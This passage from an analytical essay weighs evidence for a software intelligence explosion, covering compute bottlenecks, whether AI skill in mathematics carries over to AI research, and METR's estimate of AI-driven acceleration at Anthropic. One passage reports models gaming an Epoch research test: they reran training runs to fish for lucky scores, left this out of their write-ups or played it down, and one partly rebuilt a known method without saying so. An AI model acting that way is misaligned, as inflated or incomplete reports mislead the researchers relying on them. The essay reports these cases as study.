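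Davidson has many objections to the bottleneck argument. Economists usually estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, but an explosion would increase labour many thousandfold. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, possibly because businesses reorganise to use whatever input is plentiful. And the economic data cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that raising all staff to the level of the best would make progress six times as fast.

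The most important objection is that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments. If new methods halve the computation needed to train a given model, researchers can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. One reply is that only experiments near the scale of the largest training runs matter, and the number of those does not rise. Davidson answers that over the previous decade the world could run fewer and fewer of them, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This argument is reasonable, but it is less conclusive if much of the measured progress came from using earlier inventions at larger scales, as the evidence on transformers suggests.

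Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Within this range, he expects computing power to become a serious constraint only after labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But once labour has grown 1,000-fold, the two ends of the range give research outputs that differ by a factor of three, which is a large difference for a process that may be close to the threshold. He estimated a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training computation would grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

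### Whether theory can get around the bottleneck

Davidson's last objection is that AI research has many routes to progress, and it is enough for one of them to avoid compute-heavy experiments. He mentions small experiments, better experimental design, scaffolding and improved data. He doesn't list pure theory, but it seems an obvious candidate, because a model can work out a proof and a proof checker can confirm it without training anything.

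Suppose, then, that theory has no bottleneck but everything else can at most double its pace, as with ρ = −1. If theory supplies 2 percent of growth, the total is at most

0.98 · 2 + 0.02 · k.

Making progress ten times as fast would require k to be about 400, or about 160,000 if usable results grow only as √k. Theory could in principle take over from experiments when they stop scaling, but its share would have to grow far beyond 2 percent.

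Whether theory could sustain recursive improvement depends on how fast theoretical improvements run out. Forethought gets its p of 0.3 by multiplying 0.6, to account for duplicated work, by 0.5, because it attributes half of progress to research labour and half to experiments. For theory that needed no experiments, the second number would be 1 and p would be 0.6, so r for theory alone would be above 1 as long as β was below 0.6. But β is probably much higher for standard algorithmic problems, because many of them have little or no room left for improvement. Nobody has a useful estimate of β for the theory of deep learning.

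Most theory that could make AI cheaper eventually needs experiments. Researchers can prove how many operations a new attention method takes, but they have to train a model with it to find out whether the model still reasons well. MiniMax found the weaknesses of linear attention this way. Methods that provably leave a model's output unchanged, like speculative decoding, are an exception because they need only timing runs, which take little compute.

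Theory may therefore be more useful for making experiments more efficient than for replacing them. Whitfill and Wu's model includes a number x for how much researchers gain by extrapolating from small experiments. If researchers can learn from a run a thousandth the size of the largest, they can do a thousand times as many, and x is 1,000. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, so it doesn't affect their conclusions. But μP raised something like x for one kind of experiment by letting developers tune large models through experiments on small ones.

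A better theory of how results change with scale could do the same for choosing architectures or data. In the formula, ten times as many useful experiments have the same effect as ten times the computing power. With ρ = −1, the limit on progress would rise from 2 to 20. It would stay at 20 until someone found a way to learn from still smaller experiments. This too is a one-off gain, but a much larger one than from a faster algorithm for a single operation.

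In the extreme case, labour could replace computing power entirely. Davidson gives the toy example of researchers doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads instead of running it on a chip. Automated researchers also run on chips, so if they did this they would use far more computation than they saved. One more realistic substitute is predicting which experiments are not worth running, but this saves computation only when the predictions are right.

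### Do larger training runs inflate r?

Estimates of r rely on efficiency figures from a period when training runs were growing quickly. Some inventions help more at larger scales, so they would help less during a software intelligence explosion, when the stock of chips would be nearly fixed. The true r would therefore be lower than estimated.

Davidson illustrates this argument with invented numbers. Suppose mixture of experts reduces the computation needed by a factor of only 1.1 when researchers discover it. Training runs then grow a thousandfold, and the factor rises to 4. Anyone who calculates r from the factor of 4 credits researchers with an improvement that came mostly from extra chips. With a fixed stock of chips, the factor would have stayed at 1.1.

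He accepts that this makes an explosion less likely, but thinks the effect is small because of how companies probably measure their progress. Say a company uses 10²⁵ operations to train its best model in 2025, and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. By its own scaling curves, the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so it reports a 3.3-fold efficiency gain. To remove the effect of scale, it should use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold. Growth rates depend on the logarithms of these gains, so the correction removes about a quarter of the measured growth and of r.

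The correction shrinks further if the company compares its methods every few months, as Davidson guesses, because training runs grow less in that time. The comparison also excludes older inventions. A company that used mixture of experts in both years would not count the method's growing benefit as new progress.

Cutting r by a quarter is a small change compared with the uncertainty about r, but it would lower an estimate of 1.2 to 0.9. That estimate, however, already includes a correction for fixed hardware, which lowered r from 3 to 1.7, a cut of more than 40 percent. If the right cut were closer to a quarter, the same series of adjustments would end at about 1.6. Davidson's argument therefore supports a higher r than Forethought's 2025 forecast used, though both corrections rest on guesses.

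His reply also applies better to the companies' internal figures than to published estimates, many of which compare methods over several years and are more exposed to the problem. It doesn't resolve a related worry from the 2025 forecast, that each new scale of hardware may make new easy discoveries possible. If so, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of easy discoveries.

An algorithm with a better growth rate may save computation only above a certain problem size, called its crossover size. On a fixed stock of chips, training runs could not grow to reach that size. Lipton hoped that larger machines would eventually make some galactic algorithms useful, but a software intelligence explosion would be over too soon for that. So an algorithm would have to save computation at the sizes models already use.

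AI companies have the measurements that could settle how much scale inflates r. Davidson has asked them to publish these measurements, including how well each year's new methods perform with the previous year's amount of computation.

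## Whether success in mathematics carries over to AI research

Automated theory research could speed up AI in two ways. Programmers could turn its theorems into faster software, or the skill used to find them could also lead to better ways to train models. The theorems have contributed little so far, because many of the autumn's algorithms are faster only on inputs far larger than any real one. That would hardly matter if the skill carried over, because a system that can settle decades-old problems in mathematics might then improve AI by doing ordinary AI research, most of which involves no theorems.

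### Patel's argument

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that skill in mathematics carries over to AI research. Early in 2026 he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away or more. By November he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and the best AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months. AI's progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in autumn 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

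Patel thinks AI research suits such systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, so they value a new idea like group theory more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies want a training recipe that works, even if nobody can explain it, and they can measure whether it works. Deep learning has also needed little new theory in the past fifteen years. Much of its progress could therefore come from working persistently through well-defined problems and borrowing ideas from neighbouring fields, which AI systems already do well in mathematics.

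The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier than they did. Many researchers already knew that attention could carry information across long texts and make training easier to run in parallel, and a more persistent researcher might have combined these ideas sooner.

Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues partly support this. The transformer already had a large advantage over the LSTM in tiny training runs, so an automated search that happened to try the design would have revealed this advantage immediately. But the same search could easily have missed Hoffmann's rule for choosing model size, which helps only in large runs. Douglas also has the benefit of hindsight, since researchers in 2015 had many other combinations to try.

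Patel's best-supported claim is that AI research needs little theory, because the largest training gains on record came mainly from experiment. But if AI research needs few theorems, skill at proving them is only indirect evidence of skill at AI research. The two activities would have to share something else, which Patel suggests is persistent search with a clear test of success. The comparison therefore depends mostly on whether AI research has a test as clear as the one in mathematics.

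### Checking a proof and testing a training method

Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. An accepted proof needs checking only once and covers every case in the theorem, however large. A system can therefore make thousands of attempts and needs only one success. When an attempt fails, Lean also shows which step went wrong. Developers can use Lean's results as a reward when training the next model.

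Training methods are harder to judge than proofs because two runs of the same method differ by chance. Suppose the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point. The best of 20 runs will typically be about 1.9 points above the average, even if the new method does nothing. If a method really adds half a point, researchers would need about 32 runs with it and 32 without it for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. In mathematics, extra attempts raise the chance of finding a proof, but in tests of training methods they also produce more false successes unless somebody repeats the promising runs.

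Tests at full scale are also expensive. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would take one H100 about 2.8 million hours at full speed, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. Finding the core of Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm would have cost $1,400, even at a high price for the model's output. Researchers can test most ideas on small models, but they then have to judge whether the benefit will last as the models grow. Muon's advantage shows that it may not.

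The goal may also be harder to measure than Patel suggests. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects AI agents to be good at lowering a single number, such as a model's loss on test data. But a model with a lower loss is not always more useful to people. In post-training, he says, over 90 percent of the challenge is gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance without making the model worse at something else. The best researchers get many ideas to work together, which Lambert considers a very different skill from optimising one score.

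Some parts of AI research do have a score nearly as clear as a proof checker's result, such as the GPT-2 training contest that produced Muon. For Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, 18 AI models made 153 attempts at a version of the contest focused on optimisers. Claude Fable 5 did best. In 8.7 days, it closed 82 percent of the gap between the starting point and the human record. It closed about 41 percent in the first 24 hours and took more than a week to double that, so persistence helped, as Patel would expect, but with steeply diminishing returns.

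### Asking models to invent a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder task set by Epoch AI. Epoch chose a recent paper on SDPO, a post-training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper, each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Each model had to develop a new technique that beat a strong existing method, which meant coming up with ideas, programming them, analysing the results and deciding what to try next.

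Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain but made training much slower. With equal training time and only changes within the task's scope counted, it achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain. Sol seems to have achieved this by copying known methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would raise their scores, like picking the best of 20 runs in the example above. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Lean would have rejected a false proof, but here people had to find the problem by reading the models' records, which used some of the time that automation should have saved.

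Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither matched the original method's result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all the models by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. In a separate experiment, the testers gave Fable 5 the paper itself, and it also fell short. When a training experiment fails, the cause may be a bad idea, a programming error or a poor choice of settings, and nothing marks the faulty step the way Lean does in a proof.

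Fable 5 closed 82 percent of the gap in the speedrun and Sol only 36 percent, yet Sol did better in this test at inventing a method. With only one task of each kind, the reversal could be chance, but it is a reason not to treat a high score on a measurable task as a sign of general research skill. Owen and Bye's result covers a single innovation, and they think models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

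### Open-ended research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents without a fixed score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the main research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the leading AI conference, NeurIPS, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional credit for GPU experiments, and internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

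The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. Each agent spent less than half of its model budget, although its instructions encouraged it to use the rest. The agents asked other AI systems to review drafts, but none of the dozens of rounds produced a recommendation to accept. These reviews identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

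The authors gave the agents 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, which was not the worst problem. The agents had proposed directions much like those of the original researchers, but they dismissed these ideas after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial data, and presented the weak negative results as findings. They misjudged whether the evidence settled the question, a step that a proof checker handles in mathematics.

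Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. A different software framework might have managed the agents' time better, but when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own framework, nearly all the same problems appeared.

Neither study directly tests Patel's claim, because most of the models were older than the ones that proved the autumn's theorems. GPT-6 Astra is closer to those models, but it already had information about SDPO. Nobody seems to have published a test in which one of the theorem-proving systems has to match an unfamiliar advance in AI training. The nearest evidence is Hong (2026), *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch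 AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmarks. The tasks came from an organisation that studies AI, though, and did not involve trying to build better models.

AI's success in mathematics may be limited to certain kinds of work. Toby Ord, in an essay that Patel quotes, accepts that AI is starting to automate proof, but sees very little evidence that it can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. If AI companies need solutions more than new fields of study, lacking it might not slow them down much.

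This is a good reply for problems that someone has already stated precisely. For a Millennium Prize problem, people defined success exactly before the AI system began. But for a goal like "find a better way to train models", someone still has to choose the model size, the data and the measure of quality, and a poor choice can make a useless method look good. Developers could make these choices themselves, leave the search to AI, and still get some of the speedup Patel expects without full automation.

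### How much AI is already speeding up Anthropic

AI can make research faster long before it can do a whole project alone. The best public evidence of this is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing around fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

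The figure comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump, with no other change in pace, could explain the results if only public releases are counted, but not if unreleased models are included.

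METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors mattered in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

Computation for experiments is a separate matter from computation for training the final models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to give them more computation for experiments. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

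labour^0.55 × research computation^0.45.

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour supplies only 55 percent of the growth in the logarithm of progress. Applying that share to METR's 80 percent would leave 44 percent for AI's direct effect on labour, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. His argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do, so it is weaker than a measurement of the computation would be. The extra experiments might also have been pointless without AI to design and program them, in which case it would be fair to credit AI with part of their effect.

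METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers saw "signs of life". So the speedup came largely from people and AI working together. The speedup shows that AI helps with AI research, but it is little evidence that skill at mathematics was responsible, because help with programming and running experiments could have had the same effect.

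Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26 percent of its own AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" is the second-highest level on a scale from 0 to 5 that Epoch AI proposed, and means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of it.

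IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that Anthropic drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks from internal documents and messages. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. A model might overrate the contribution of models like itself. The tasks Claude leads may also make up a different share of researchers' time, and they may differ in importance from the rest. If those tasks did take up 26 percent of all working time and Claude did them instantly, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to 1.35-fold. Most of any larger speedup would have to come from work that people still lead.

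Anthropic has also measured something closer to judgment by asking Claude to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. That is quick progress on the ability that Kirgis and colleagues found lacking, but choosing one good step is easier than noticing, several days into a project, that the whole approach has failed.

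### Whether the speedup can sustain itself

AI could double the pace of research without starting an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires each improvement to lead to further improvements fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty of the work. Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself. If it is five times too weak, a 10 percent improvement from outside the loop leads to another 2 percent, then 0.4 percent, and so on, for a total of 12.5 percent.

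Naam points out that keeping up the recent pace has taken exponentially more resources and that ideas get harder to find. In September, he wrote that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's report six weeks later is strong evidence that progress at one company had sped up, but it doesn't refute his main estimate, because even a weak feedback loop makes progress faster while outside investment and chip supply keep growing. Naam's estimate is far more pessimistic than Forethought's, whose median for the returns to software research is 1.2, slightly above the threshold. He acknowledges that better data are needed and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

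METR's result can also support a much faster forecast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. Some progress comes from larger training runs, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, that would take four to nine times as much labour. Discoveries have also become harder during the months of faster progress, so she estimates that the labour boost needed today is perhaps tenfold. If such boosts compound as AI improves, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

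Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold boost, close to Cotra's figure, but such reports are weak evidence. In an earlier review of a survey of Anthropic's staff, METR (2026) warned that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Cotra's calculation also partly supports the sceptics, because in it doubling the pace takes about ten times as much labour, and the boost must keep growing to hold the new pace. She and Naam disagree about whether AI will improve quickly enough to sustain that growth.

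Lambert thinks success in mathematics won't carry over to AI research. Recursive self-improvement requires that models can build their successors, that each round brings larger gains than the last, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions, because adding agents and computation to a problem also produces more repetition and waste. He therefore predicts that progress will be closer to linear than exponential, even with AI at the centre of development.

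Lambert made this prediction in March, and events since then have gone against it, at least at Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot judge that finding, because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. A year of faster progress also would not show that friction will stay low as models and companies become more complicated, since Lambert expected a year or more of rapid progress anyway.

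The answer may depend on the kind of research. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect fast progress where success is easy to verify, such as in making existing AI systems cheaper to run. AlphaEvolve's faster training code and NVIDIA's week-long search for better attention code fit that expectation. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that such gains will lead to explosive progress, because the open-ended parts of research would limit the overall speed. If those parts take a fifth of the time, making everything else a hundred times faster makes research as a whole 4.8 times faster. That would still be an enormous change for an AI company, and the possible speedup would be greater if agents could also do some of the open-ended work.
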